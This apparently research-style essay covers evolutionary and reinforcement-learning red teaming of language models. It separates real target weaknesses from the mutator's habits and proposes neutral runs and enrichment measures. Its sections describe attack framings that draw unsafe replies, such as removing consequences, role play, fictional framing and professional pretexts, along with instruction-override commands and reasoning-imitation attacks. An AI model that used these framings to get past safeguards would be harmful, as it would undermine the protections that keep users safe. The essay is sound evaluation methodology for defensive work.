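# Separating real weaknesses from the mutator's habits in evolutionary prompt search

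## How evolutionary prompt search works and why recurring content is ambiguous

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to learn how it fails. With language models, it mostly means looking for prompts that bring out offensive, dangerous or otherwise unwanted answers. Writing such prompts by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers now often use other language models to write them. Evolutionary prompt search is one way to automate this work. A program keeps a collection of prompts, has a language model write altered versions of them, tries these on the model under test, and keeps the ones that do best. The resulting prompts often resemble one another in odd ways. A word, theme, framing or structure that recurs among them is called a motif. A motif may expose a weakness of the model under test, or it may only reflect what the prompt-writing model tends to write.

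The best-known early case comes from reinforcement learning, which changes the attacking model's weights so that successful kinds of prompt become more likely, whereas an evolutionary search usually changes only the collection of prompts. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher write questions for a chatbot built on the same model, while a smaller classifier scored the replies. Before any training, 3.7% of half a million questions drew an offensive reply. Fine-tuning the attacker on the successful questions raised the rate to 8.7%. Reinforcement learning came next, with a penalty that kept the attacker near its starting point. The rate was 13.9% under the strongest penalty and 42.3% under the weakest, where 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", typically asking what the chatbot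 would do if nobody could see it.

Perez and colleagues do not report how common the word was before training, and the 78% is hard to interpret without that figure. If 2% of the questions generated before training contained the word, training multiplied its share by 39, but if 40% did, training less than doubled it. At least one of those questions did contain it, because the paper's examples of successful questions from before training include one about becoming invisible.

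The published rates imply a minimum success rate for questions containing "invisible". Questions without the word made up only 22% of the total, so even if all of them drew offensive replies, at least 20.3 of the 42.3 percentage points came from questions with it. By the classifier's scoring, then, at least 26% of the questions with the word drew an offensive reply, about seven times the untrained rate. Whether invisibility itself was the weakness is less clear. The same group of successful questions includes ones about stealing without getting caught and about a day without rules, so the chatbot may have answered badly whenever a question took away the consequences. On the other hand, replies in which the chatbot itself named "invisibility" were offensive 46.3% of the time, and some of them answered plain questions about superpowers. The attacker and chatbot were also the same underlying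 model, so a topic that came easily to one probably came easily to the other.

### One generation of a search

Evolutionary prompt search starts from initial prompts called seeds. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) used 50 seeds, sampled once from four public collections of harmful questions. A model or program called the mutator then writes new prompts by rewriting an earlier one or combining several. Each new prompt goes to the target, the model under test. Shelar and Desell used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, as both mutator and target.

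The target's answer goes to the judge: the model, classifier or rule that scores it and so decides which prompts survive. Here the judge was OpenAI's moderation model, which rates a text from 0 to 1 for illicit content. A fixed rule cut the score by 15% if the answer looked like a refusal. Leaving that rule aside, the score of a prompt *x* is

*f*(*x*) = *J*(*y*), with *y* drawn from *T*(*x*),

where *T* is the target and *J* the judge. The word "drawn" matters. A language model samples its answers, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a failure on the next, and the score rests on a single draw.

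Each cycle ends by selecting the parents of the next generation. Shelar and Desell sort similar prompts into groups called species and normally take parents from one species at random. When the average score stops rising, the program uses the best prompt of the best species instead. The cycle repeats until the search has scored 2,000 different prompts.

Other systems set up the mutator differently. *ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) gives it separate operations, including word substitution, negation, paraphrase, and translation into another language and back. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) describes a version in which the mutator also receives the history of earlier attempts, so it can build on them and presumably also copy whatever they had in common.

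Some searches add an archive to keep their results diverse. In *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), the archive is a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles, with one prompt in each cell. The program picks a prompt from the grid and, separately, a cell for its offspring. The mutator rewrites the prompt once to fit the cell's risk category and once to fit its attack style, and a filter discards near-copies of the parent. The judge then compares the target's answer to the new prompt with its answer to the prompt already in the cell, and the cell keeps whichever prompt drew the more unsafe answer. *RainbowPlus* (2025) extends this method by letting a cell hold several prompts.

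Samvelyan and colleagues choose the grid cell in advance partly because the mutator's biases could otherwise lead it to neglect entire categories. This encourages variety only along the grid's axes, so a hundred prompts can fill a hundred cells and still share a motif that neither axis measures. An attack style may also recur across a whole row only because the designers put it on the list.

### Six explanations for one motif

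If most of the prompts that survive a search share a theme, the target may really be weak against it. Targets do affect which prompts survive. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes preliminary experiments at OpenAI in which an attacker trained against a single model often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Adding target models with different strengths counteracted this.

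Recurring content may also come from the mutator prior, the distribution of prompts the mutator produces when none of its input depends on the target. Language models tend to reuse certain settings, names and phrases, and this tendency affects every prompt a mutator rewrites. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) studied the evolution of small programs and attributed the convergence it found to the mutator. A neutral run, in which the search accepts every valid change, measures this tendency directly.

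Recurring content can also come from the seeds and the mutator's instructions. A theme present in many seeds can be common at the end without any selection, and a mutator told to try role play will write role play. In *Mutation Without Variation*, the exact wording of the instruction strongly affected how fast the programs converged, and instructions that looked alike could have very different effects.

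The judge can also make content recur if certain words lead it to give a higher score to an answer that a careful reader would consider harmless.

Common descent is easier to overlook. All offspring of a successful prompt inherit its features, including those that had nothing to do with its success. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), where the evolving prompts steered simulated market agents, the whole final population descended from a single founder in 8 of 10 runs under one selection rule, and in none of 10 neutral runs. Shelar and Desell found a similar pattern in red teaming. In one configuration, 70 prompts that belonged to no species scored above 0.9, and the researchers linked 34 of them to one seed, about a technique for breaking into databases. A second configuration, with the same seeds, mutator, target and judge but a different measure of similarity, ended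 with 21 top-scoring species spread over 20 topics. Part of the difference comes from the counting method, since a species counts once however many variants it holds. But the target was the same in both configurations, so its weaknesses can't fully explain why so many prompts in the first were linked to one seed.

The last explanation is noise. Among 2,000 prompts scored on one answer each, some score well by luck. Selection favours those prompts, and their wording passes to the next generation.

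These causes can act together, and they cannot be told apart by how often a motif appears. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, examined a case that again used reinforcement learning, splitting the loop into six candidate mechanisms. Late in training, in two of three set-ups, one four-word opening began 80 to 92% of all attacks. Attacks with that opening succeeded only somewhat more often than the rest: 62% against 52% in one set-up, and 60% against 47% in the other. Tava leaves open whether this advantage comes from the judge, the target or the content of the attacks, and ran each set-up only once.

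### What makes a motif a genuine vulnerability

A claim about the target needs a comparison. A motif marks a genuine vulnerability if adding it raises the true failure rate above that of matched prompts without it. In symbols, the quantity of interest is

Δ = P(failure | prompt with the motif) − P(failure | matched prompt without it),

and the motif qualifies if Δ is greater than zero. "Matched" means that the two prompts make the same request in much the same form and go to the same target under the same settings.

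The attack success rate, the usual statistic in the field, differs from the terms of this formula. It is the share of attempts that the judge scores as a failure of the target. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the judge from an ideal success criterion, which can be thought of as an expert's ruling on whether an answer violates the stated policy. The attack success rate only estimates how often attacks succeed by that criterion, and the estimate is poor if the judge is poor.

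The other difference is that a prompt search has no control group. Chouldechova and colleagues draw a parallel with clinical trials, where nobody would accept a comparison of two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, however many patients took part. The output of a prompt search allows even less of a comparison, because it contains only the prompts that survived selection. If prompts with a motif succeed 90% of the time, the motif may have contributed nothing, since the same requests might succeed just as often without it. Conversely, a motif that works on only one attempt in five is a serious finding if matched prompts without it work on one in fifty.

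Tava's comparison of openings is closer to a matched comparison but still isn't one. Attacks with and without the common opening can differ in many other ways, and, as Tava points out, an attacker that has written one pattern many times may have become better at carrying it out.

### Why the search found it and whether it works

Why a search returned a particular motif and whether that motif works on the target are separate questions, and the answer to one does not determine the answer to the other. What a search returns depends on its seeds, its mutator, its judge and chance, so investigators explain a motif's appearance by running the search again with one of these changed. They test whether the motif works by replay, which means sending finished prompts to the target again, many times, outside the search.

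| | Motif raises the true failure rate | Motif does not raise it |
|---|---|---|
| **Mutator proposes it often** | A habit of the mutator and a real weakness of the target. The search finds it early and repeats it. | A habit only. The motif rides along in prompts that succeed for other reasons. |
| **Mutator proposes it rarely** | A real weakness that the search may find late or miss. | Usually absent from the results. If it recurs, descent, the judge or chance is the likely cause. |

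Asking whether a result is an "artefact or vulnerability" leaves out the top left cell, where both are true. A mutator may write role play whenever it can while role play also weakens the target's refusals, so proving the habit would not rule out the weakness. The "invisible" questions could well belong in this cell, but nobody can place them there with confidence without the missing base rate and a matched comparison.

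GPT-Red illustrates the bottom left. Early in its training, the attacker wrote simple commands to disregard previous instructions. A stronger attack, text that imitates the target's own reasoning, emerged only later. An evaluation that stopped early would have found many of the simple commands and probably none of the stronger attacks.

### Who is misled by a wrong answer

If developers mistake a harmless theme for a weakness and filter it or train the target to refuse it, users lose legitimate answers and the actual cause of the failures remains. The next search may even seem to show an improvement, because prompts with the theme now fail. A real weakness can also remain if developers describe it too narrowly. For example, a chatbot that has learned to deflect questions about invisibility may still answer badly when asked about a day without rules. Wallace and colleagues say more generally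 that models trained on limited collections of attacks quickly overfit to the patterns in them and stay vulnerable to an adversary who adapts. In the earlier *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava notes that a repetitive attacker also gives the defending model a narrower range of failures to learn from. Developers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real weakness because they know the mutator tends to produce the theme.

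The danger for evaluators is that the results can leave out weaknesses. *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) describes how training on success alone reinforces the first few prompts that work and misses others that would have worked equally well. Someone who reads such output as a full list of weaknesses will assume the target is robust to attacks that were never tried. Perez and colleagues warned against reading their own method's results this way. They wrote that a biased attacker puts more probability on some topics than on others, so they generated hundreds of thousands of questions and advised examining small groups of failures as well as large ones.

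## What the mutator writes when nothing is selected

A neutral run measures how common a motif is in the mutator's output without selection. The mutator rewrites a seed, and a program checks that the new version is valid, for example that it has the right format and length. Every valid version becomes the next prompt to rewrite, without being sent to a target or scored by a judge. The model, instructions, seeds and validity checks are the same as in the real search. Investigators produce many independent chains of rewrites from each seed and record how many contain the motif at each step.

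Prompts written without selection provide a base rate, which the Gopher experiment lacked for the word "invisible". If a fictional professor appears in 60% of a search's final prompts and 55% of these neutral prompts, the mutator alone accounts for most of that frequency.

### Three hundred mutations of a small program

The most detailed neutral run so far is in *Mutation Without Variation*, where Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky had language models mutate short computer programs that steer an agent around a grid. Each request contained the current program, the rules of the programming language and a one-line instruction. If the answer broke the rules, the model received the error and tried again. The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, and combined 50 wordings of the instruction with three starting programs, giving 150 chains of 300 mutations each.

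The researchers counted the different programs and skeletons in each chain. A skeleton is a program with its details blanked out, leaving only the arrangement of conditions, loops and sequences. Changing a left turn to a right turn produces a new program with the same skeleton.

For comparison, another 150 chains used a classical mutation method, which replaces a random part of the program with randomly generated code. Those chains visited about 270 programs and 143 skeletons each, while the median language-model chain visited about 10 skeletons. Of the 150 language-model chains, 71% visited fewer than 100 programs and 87% visited fewer than 20 skeletons. In that 87%, therefore, over 93% of the mutations led back to a skeleton the chain had already visited. A shortage of possible programs can't explain this, because random mutation kept finding new ones under the same rules.

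Most chains found little new after 50 to 100 steps. Many fell into short cycles, and one spent most of its 300 steps alternating between two programs. Others stayed near one program for dozens of steps, then jumped to a very different one and got stuck again.

To compare wordings of the instruction, the researchers repeated four of them 30 times each from the same starting program:

| Instruction asked for | Mean different programs | Mean different skeletons |
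|---|---|---|
| "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| a program "slightly restructured" | 44 | 16 |
| "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |

The "minor but meaningful" instruction produced 41 programs from the smallest starting program, while five others that asked for slight, minor or small changes each produced only 4. However, four of the 50 wordings asked for "creative" or "exploratory" changes, and all four reached at least 20 skeletons from every starting program. The only other wording that did so asked for "structural changes".

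The starting program also affected variety, mainly at the surface. Of the 44 chains that reached 100 different programs, 35 began from the largest starting program, and 29 of those 35 still visited fewer than 20 skeletons. A longer program has more details that can change while its structure stays the same. The same is probably true of long prompts, so counting distinct wordings would make a mutator look more varied than it is.

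Seven models then ran under the same four wordings. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs and a single skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons. The order of the models stayed largely the same across wordings, and the versions with reasoning explored more. But each combination of model and wording had only one chain, and a single chain can be unrepresentative. In the main experiment, one chain under the "exploratory" wording visited 162 programs from the medium-sized starting program, while 30 later chains with the same model, wording and starting program averaged 269.

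It is uncertain how far this carries over to attack prompts, because the programs came from a tiny artificial language and ordinary English leaves far more room for variation. The counts measure only repetition within a chain. A chain can repeat itself without resembling any other, so a study of motifs also needs to check whether separate chains converge on similar text.

### Repeated rewriting of text and images

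Ordinary text falls into cycles as well. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds, each time starting from the latest version. Successive versions tended to alternate between two forms. The researchers measured this as

τ = 1 − average of *d*(*T*ᵢ, *T*ᵢ₋₂),

where *d* is the edit distance between a version and the one two rounds earlier, scaled from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means perfect alternation. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60 and Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.86. Repeated translation into another language and back, which ToxSearch uses as a mutation, scored 0.87 in a related test.

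The cycles persisted at higher temperatures, with random switching between four instructions, and with rotation among four models. When the model received the previous version as well as the current one and had to produce something different from both, it moved into a three-step cycle. A mutator that receives its own history may therefore repeat itself in a different pattern from one that receives only the current prompt.

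In each round the researchers generated ten paraphrases and kept the one the model rated most probable, which is a form of selection, so the run was not strictly neutral. When they kept a random paraphrase instead, the cycles were weaker. Paraphrasing also preserves meaning, so the experiment can reveal recurring wording but not recurring themes.

Looser instructions let the content itself change. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, a different team from the one that tested Gopher, put 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 rewrites, with five chains per text. The instruction was to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, then fitted a line for each property:

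final value = *I* + *s* × initial value.

If *s* is 0, all chains end at the same value wherever they start, and if *s* is 1, the differences between the starting texts remain in full. For *s* between 0 and 1, a chain would leave the value *I*/(1 − *s*) unchanged. Texts moved more strongly towards a common value when the instructions were looser, and more strongly in toxicity than in length. Texts late in a chain often differed significantly from texts after one rewrite, so rewriting each seed once is a poor guide to what a mutator will write after many rewrites.

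The clearest case of separate chains ending in the same place is *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025), in which one model drew a picture from a description, another described the picture, and the first then drew from the new description. The researchers ran 700 loops of 100 rounds each, starting from 100 varied descriptions at seven temperature settings. Although the loops had no goal, they ended in about 12 kinds of scene, including lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. The count depends on the clustering method, which found 15 to 20 groups for most temperatures when the researchers analysed each one separately. The overlap between loops with unrelated beginnings matters more than the exact count.

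Hintze and colleagues also tried 16 pairings of four drawing models with four describing models. The choice of describing model, which writes the text, explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the text changed at each step, while the drawing model explained 0.2%. Most of the variation came from neither. In loops of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures settled after about 100 rounds and sometimes switched to another generic scene several hundred rounds later, according to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*. The program chains made similar jumps.

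Statistical theory offers one reason why chains forget where they began. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, drew on a result about learners who each see data *d* from the previous learner, infer an explanation *h* and produce data for the next. If every learner samples an explanation with probability

*p*(*h* | *d*) ∝ *p*(*d* | *h*) *p*(*h*),

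then in the long run explanations appear with frequency *p*(*h*). That is the learners' prior, meaning what they believed before they saw any data. In one test, GPT-4 guessed the lifespan of a man of a given age. The program drew the next man's age at random between 1 and that guess, and asked again. The researchers ran 100 such chains of 12 steps for each quantity. Lifespans settled after about 2 steps, while film revenues took about 11.

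A prompt mutator fits this theory only loosely, because it rewrites text and has no explanation to infer. The proof also assumes that learners sample their answers, and *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) distinguishes sampling from deterministic choice in language models. Perez, Kovač and colleagues avoid assuming that language models have priors in the human sense. It is safer to treat a neutral run as a measurement of what one mutator does under one set of instructions.

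### The missing experiment and a precedent from biology

No neutral run on attack prompts appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026, which makes some existing results hard to interpret. For example, Shelar and Desell found that their top-scoring prompts became less diverse in meaning under every configuration, with ten runs of each. All the configurations selected prompts by the judge's score, so it is unclear how much of the narrowing the mutator would have produced alone. The closest substitute is *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026), which altered 97 benchmark prompts with seven kinds of mutation and did not use the targets' answers to guide the changes. The study tested developers' published safety claims about their models, so it compared each altered prompt with its seed and did not measure what the mutations tended to add.

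Biologists met the same problem in phage display, a method for finding peptides (short protein fragments) that stick to a chosen target molecule. Researchers start with up to a billion viruses that carry different peptides on their surfaces. They expose the viruses to the target, wash away those that don't stick, let the rest multiply in bacteria and repeat. A peptide can become common because it binds the target or because its virus multiplies quickly. To tell these causes apart, Matochko, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Prospective identification of parasitic sequences in phage display screens*, let the viruses multiply with no target present. They identified 770 peptides whose viruses multiplied quickly, and 197 of these had already appeared in papers, theses, patents and other reports as finds from the same type of library. One had turned up in screens against 13 unrelated targets. Yet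 other laboratories had confirmed that many of the 770 did bind their targets, so a peptide that becomes common without the target needs checking but may still be a real find.

### A protocol for prompts

A neutral run must use the real search's instructions word for word. In the program experiment, changing one line moved the average from 1.7 skeletons to 140, so a run with simplified instructions would measure a different mutator. If the search alternates between several operations, or names a risk category and an attack style as Rainbow Teaming does, the neutral run needs the same options in the same proportions. Some mutators also receive the target's replies or scores. Deleting these would change the instructions, so investigators have to replace them with sham feedback, which looks real but carries no information about the target.

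The run without selection must also start from the same seeds as the run with selection. In *A comparative analysis of sequence composition in different lots*, Sinkjaer, Sloth and colleagues (2025) let two production batches of the same phage library multiply for three rounds without a target. The two batches had no peptides in common, and different amino acids became more frequent in each. Two samples of seeds from the same collection of harmful questions could likewise lead the same mutator to different motifs.

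Chains that begin with harmful questions may drift into harmless ones, since nothing selects for staying harmful. The motif's frequency in harmless prompts would be a poor baseline for a search full of harmful requests, but rejecting those prompts would add a kind of selection that the real search may not have. It is better to keep them, record whether each prompt still makes its seed's request, and report the motif's frequency both among all prompts and among those that still make the request.

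Neutral chains, which are run without selection, should be about as long as the lines of descent in the real search. In a search that stops at 2,000 prompts spread over many lines of descent, few prompts are likely to be hundreds of rewrites away from a seed. Investigators can count the rewrites between each final prompt and its seed, then compare that prompt with neutral prompts at the same distance. This also avoids having to decide when a chain has settled, which is hard to do if chains can change suddenly after hundreds of rewrites.

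The number of chains matters more than the number of prompts, because 300 prompts from a chain that alternates between two texts amount to little more than two observations. If a motif appears in 10% of chains at a given step, 100 chains measure that rate to within about 6 percentage points, and 400 chains to within about 3. Rare motifs also need large samples, since 300 chains have about a 5% chance of missing a motif whose true rate is 1%. The neutral frequency needs to be accurate because enrichment is the motif's frequency under real selection divided by its neutral frequency.

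Running eight chains from each of 50 seeds would give 400 chains. At 20 rewrites per chain, that is 8,000 calls to the mutator, plus any retries, and none to the target or judge. Chains from the same seed will resemble one another, so the margins above are somewhat too narrow. Estimating the uncertainty by resampling whole seeds, rather than individual chains, would account for this.

When a search combines several parents, its neutral version keeps a population rather than separate chains and chooses parents and survivors at random, which gives chance a larger role. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) models a body of text that is repeatedly resampled, and proves that a word with no advantage that holds *k* of *M* places eventually takes over with probability *k*/*M*. If rewriting left motifs intact, a motif in one of 50 seeds would eventually take over in 2% of neutral populations,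 and a motif in ten of them would take over in 20%. A single neutral population is therefore weak evidence about the mutator, so investigators need many independent ones.

The last problem is choosing the motif. Investigators usually notice it while reading the search's results, which biases the comparison. Thousands of prompts contain so many words, settings and structures that some will, by luck, be more common than in the neutral run, and readers notice those. One remedy is to look for motifs in half of the search runs, write down an exact definition, and then count matches only in the other half and in the neutral run. The split should keep whole runs together, because prompts from one run share ancestors. Whoever counts the matches, whether a person or a model, should not know which prompts came from the search.

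Alternatively, a program can count every phrase and structure on a list fixed in advance and correct for the number of comparisons. In one analysis, Matochko and colleagues found 606 fast-multiplying peptides before this correction and 219 after.

In either case, the definition should cover structure as well as wording. A mutator may write about a nurse in one prompt and a pilot in the next, and a word count would miss that both are professionals who say they need the answer for work. Replacing names, jobs, places and quantities with placeholders reduces each prompt to a rough template that can be counted. Software that groups prompts by meaning can help, but investigators should choose the similarity measure before they see the results. Shelar and Desell applied two such measures to the same 3,139 prompts at the same nominal threshold and got different groups.

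## How proposal frequency and selection combine

A neutral run measures only how often the mutator proposes a motif. The effect of selection is easiest to calculate in reinforcement learning, where a formula relates each prompt's probabilities before and after training.

### The formula for reinforcement learning

An attacker rewarded only for success may drift into gibberish, so researchers usually penalise it for moving away from the model it started as. Hong and colleagues write out this objective for red teaming. In simplified form, training looks for the distribution of prompts π that maximises

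E[*R*(*x*)] − β Σ π(*x*) log(π(*x*)/π₀(*x*)).

Here *R*(*x*) is the average score of prompt *x*, π₀ is the starting model's distribution, and β is the strength of the penalty. The sum, called the KL divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, solve the problem in a few lines. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, they include a term λ(Σ π(*x*) − 1), then set the derivative with respect to each π(*x*) to zero:

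*R*(*x*) − β[log(π(*x*)/π₀(*x*)) + 1] + λ = 0.

Rearranging this gives log π(*x*) = log π₀(*x*) + *R*(*x*)/β + a constant, and therefore

π(*x*) = π₀(*x*) exp(*R*(*x*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The same form appears in physics as the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language-model researchers largely rediscovered it on their own.

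Taking logarithms, as *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also does, turns the formula into a way of measuring reward:

β log(π(*x*)/π₀(*x*)) = *R*(*x*) − β log *Z*.

Since *Z* is the same for every prompt, the log ratio of final to starting probability gives a prompt's reward up to a constant, which cancels when we compare two prompts. The final probability alone doesn't give the reward, so the "invisible" questions needed a base rate.

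Suppose an attacker initially writes prompt A 20 times as often as prompt B, and that A succeeds 30% of the time and B 60%. After ideal training, the ratio of A to B is 20 × exp(−0.3/β). When β is 0.3, A still leads by about 7 to 1. At 0.1 they are about equally common, and at 0.05 B leads by about 20 to 1. Which prompt is more common therefore depends on β, a training setting unrelated to the target. If A and B succeeded equally often, A would keep its 20 to 1 lead at every β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes the related point that with a weak penalty and equal rewards, even the ideal solution tends to concentrate on a few outputs.

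A motif occurs in many prompts of different quality. Selection multiplies its frequency by the average of exp(*R*/β) over the starting prompts that contain it, divided by the same average over all starting prompts. When β is small, a few excellent prompts dominate the motif's average. For example, if β = 0.1 and one in 100 of a motif's prompts always succeeds while the rest never do, its average is about 221. A motif whose prompts all succeed half the time has an average of about 148, so it would grow less even though its mean success rate is 50 times as high.

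All of this describes ideal training, but Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that developers rarely train models to convergence. Practical training can also miss the ideal solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested very small models, which choose each symbol based only on the previous one, from eight random starting points. In all eight cases, nearly every output eventually earned the reward, but variety collapsed and the outputs moved further from the intended distribution. A real attacker may therefore stop producing a prompt that works as well as those it still produces, and the log ratio is only a rough guide to reward.

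### The evolutionary version

The mathematics of an evolutionary search needs a selection step and a mutation step. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of prompts with motif *x*, and *w*(*x*) the rate at which the judge scores them as successes. If each prompt leaves offspring in proportion to its success rate, selection changes the share to

*s*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) *w*(*x*) / *w̄*,

where *w̄* is the average success rate of the population. In the mutation step, most children keep their parent's motif, but a fraction *m* revert to the mutator's defaults. The share in the next generation is

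*p*′(*x*) = (1 − *m*) *s*(*x*) + *m* *q*(*x*),

where *q*(*x*) is the motif's frequency in a neutral run.

With no reversion, *t* generations of selection multiply the starting share by *w*(*x*)^*t*, apart from a constant factor. This equals exp(*t* log *w*(*x*)), the same form as the reinforcement-learning formula, with log *w* as the reward and *t* in place of 1/β. Running a search for longer therefore has much the same effect as weakening the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* finds a similar pattern during idealised training, where the log ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly.

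Suppose that every prompt contains either motif A or motif B. The mutator proposes A 20 times as often, but B succeeds twice as often, with a success rate of 0.6 against A's 0.3. Under selection alone, the ratio of A to B halves each generation, from 20 to 10, 5, 2.5 and then 1.25. B overtakes A only in the fifth generation, so a search that stopped after four would return more prompts with A, the weaker attack.

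Reversion can keep A ahead permanently:

| Children that revert | B's share after 4 generations | After 5 | After 10 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 62% | 98% | 100% |
| 20% | 27% | 35% | 59% | 62% |
| 60% | 9% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

While B is rare, selection nearly doubles its share each generation, and reversion then removes a fraction *m* of its offspring. Before counting new proposals from the mutator, B's share is therefore multiplied by about 2(1 − *m*) each generation. If 20% of offspring revert, this factor is 1.6 and B spreads. If 60% revert, it is 0.8, so B's descendants die out and only new proposals keep B in the population. B never becomes the majority if more than about 27% revert. Loose instructions probably raise *m*, because texts rewritten under them in the repeated-rewriting experiments moved more strongly towards a common value.

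Enrichment, *E*(*x*), corrects for the mutator's habits by dividing a motif's frequency under real selection by its neutral frequency.

In the bottom row of the table, A makes up 90% of the prompts but has an enrichment of only 0.94, because it was even more common without selection. B makes up 10% and has an enrichment of 2.2. Ranking the two by enrichment instead of by prompt count correctly puts B first.

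The size of the enrichment is harder to interpret. B is always twice as effective as A, but its long-run enrichment is 21 with no reversion, 13 with 20% and 2.2 with 60%. Two searches with different mutators can therefore report very different enrichments for the same weakness. If the population has settled and investigators know *m*, they can recover the relative success rate from

*w*(*x*)/*w̄* = (1 − *m*/*E*) / (1 − *m*).

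For the bottom row, this gives about 1.8 for B and 0.9 for A, which is the correct twofold difference. Real searches fit the model less closely because many keep only the best-scoring prompts, which speeds up selection, and because small populations add a lot of randomness.

### Evidence from mutation in biology

Evolutionary biologists have studied the same problem with DNA, where some mutations arise much more often than others. Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution*, review the theory and the experiments. When useful mutations are so rare that one usually takes over before another appears, the odds that a population evolves change *j* instead of change *k* are

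(*u*ⱼ/*u*ₖ) × (*F*ⱼ/*F*ₖ),

where *u* is the mutation rate and *F* is the chance that a new mutation takes over. A twofold difference in mutation rate matters exactly as much as a twofold difference in the chance of taking over.

The same rule applies to a prompt search that stops at its first success, if the mutator writes each prompt from scratch. In the example above, the odds that the first success contains A would be 20 × 0.3 to 1 × 0.6, or 10 to 1.

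Yampolsky and Stoltzfus examined what happens when mutations are more frequent, so that several compete at once. According to Cano and colleagues' summary, the influence of mutation bias weakens but persists well beyond the rare-mutation case. In later simulations, the influence was nearly proportional when a new mutation appeared about every 10,000 generations. Most of it disappeared as the supply rose from one mutation every 100 generations to one per generation. For prompts, the equivalent of mutation supply is how often the mutator proposes B at all. If it proposes B once in 1,000 prompts, a search that scores 2,000 prompts has about a 14% chance of never trying B, however well B works.

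In an unusually direct test, MacLean and colleagues, whose data the review reanalyses, exposed 284 separate cultures of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* to an antibiotic and identified 35 resistance mutations in one gene. Mutation rates were known for 11 of these and varied 30-fold, while the expected chance of taking over varied only about twofold. How often each mutation evolved was roughly proportional to its mutation rate, and the two most common mutations had only middling fitness. Similarly, when Rokyta and colleagues let 20 populations of a virus adapt, the most common change appeared six times and was only the fourth fittest.

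Those results are correlations, but Horton and colleagues changed the mutation process directly. One strain of a related bacterium regained its ability to move through the same mutation more than 95% of the time, while another strain used many different genes. The researchers removed a mutation hotspot from the first strain and built it into the second, without changing the gene's protein. Afterward, the second strain relied on that mutation and the first no longer did. *Mutational hotspots lead to robust but suboptimal adaptive outcomes in certain environments* adds that a hotspot can mask fitter routes.

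Stoltzfus and McCandlish (2017), in *Mutational Biases Influence Parallel Adaptation*, tested the idea across species using transitions, a class of DNA changes that arise more often than the alternative class, transversions. There are twice as many possible transversions, so without mutation bias the expected ratio of transitions to transversions is 1 to 2. Cano and colleagues report ratios of 304 to 83 in the laboratory and 132 to 99 in nature among adaptive changes that had evolved repeatedly. Selection had favoured these changes, but how often each type arose by mutation still affected which ones became common.

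Over time, adaptation also uses up the helpful mutations that a population produces easily. Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025), in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, built strains of *E. coli* whose mutations ranged from 97% transitions to 98% transversions. According to *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, strains biased towards normally rare types had access to more beneficial mutations, while those with an exaggerated version of the natural bias had up to ten times fewer. Something similar could happen when developers repeatedly search with one mutator and repair what it finds. The failures it reaches easily would disappear, and later searches would look reassuring even if other failures remained.

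### Inheritance and independent runs

Biologists call it hitchhiking when a harmless mutation spreads because it sits beside a helpful one on the same piece of DNA. A useless motif can spread through prompts in the same way. For example, if a prompt succeeds because it presents a request as fiction, and it also mentions a lighthouse, the prompts derived from it may keep the lighthouse too.

Hitchhiking can produce a very large enrichment. Suppose only one seed in 50 contains a lighthouse, which has no effect on the score, but that seed also has an effective framing, and its descendants take over the population. If each rewrite has a 5% chance of dropping the lighthouse, about 60% of prompts still contain it after ten rewrites. In neutral runs with the same drop rate, the average would be 1.2%, so the lighthouse has an enrichment of 50.

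The hundreds of lighthouse prompts in that population all come from one event, so they count as one observation. The independent run is the natural unit of evidence. MacLean and colleagues counted the cultures in which a mutation had evolved, not the millions of cells that carried it, and Stoltzfus and McCandlish likewise counted separate evolutionary events.

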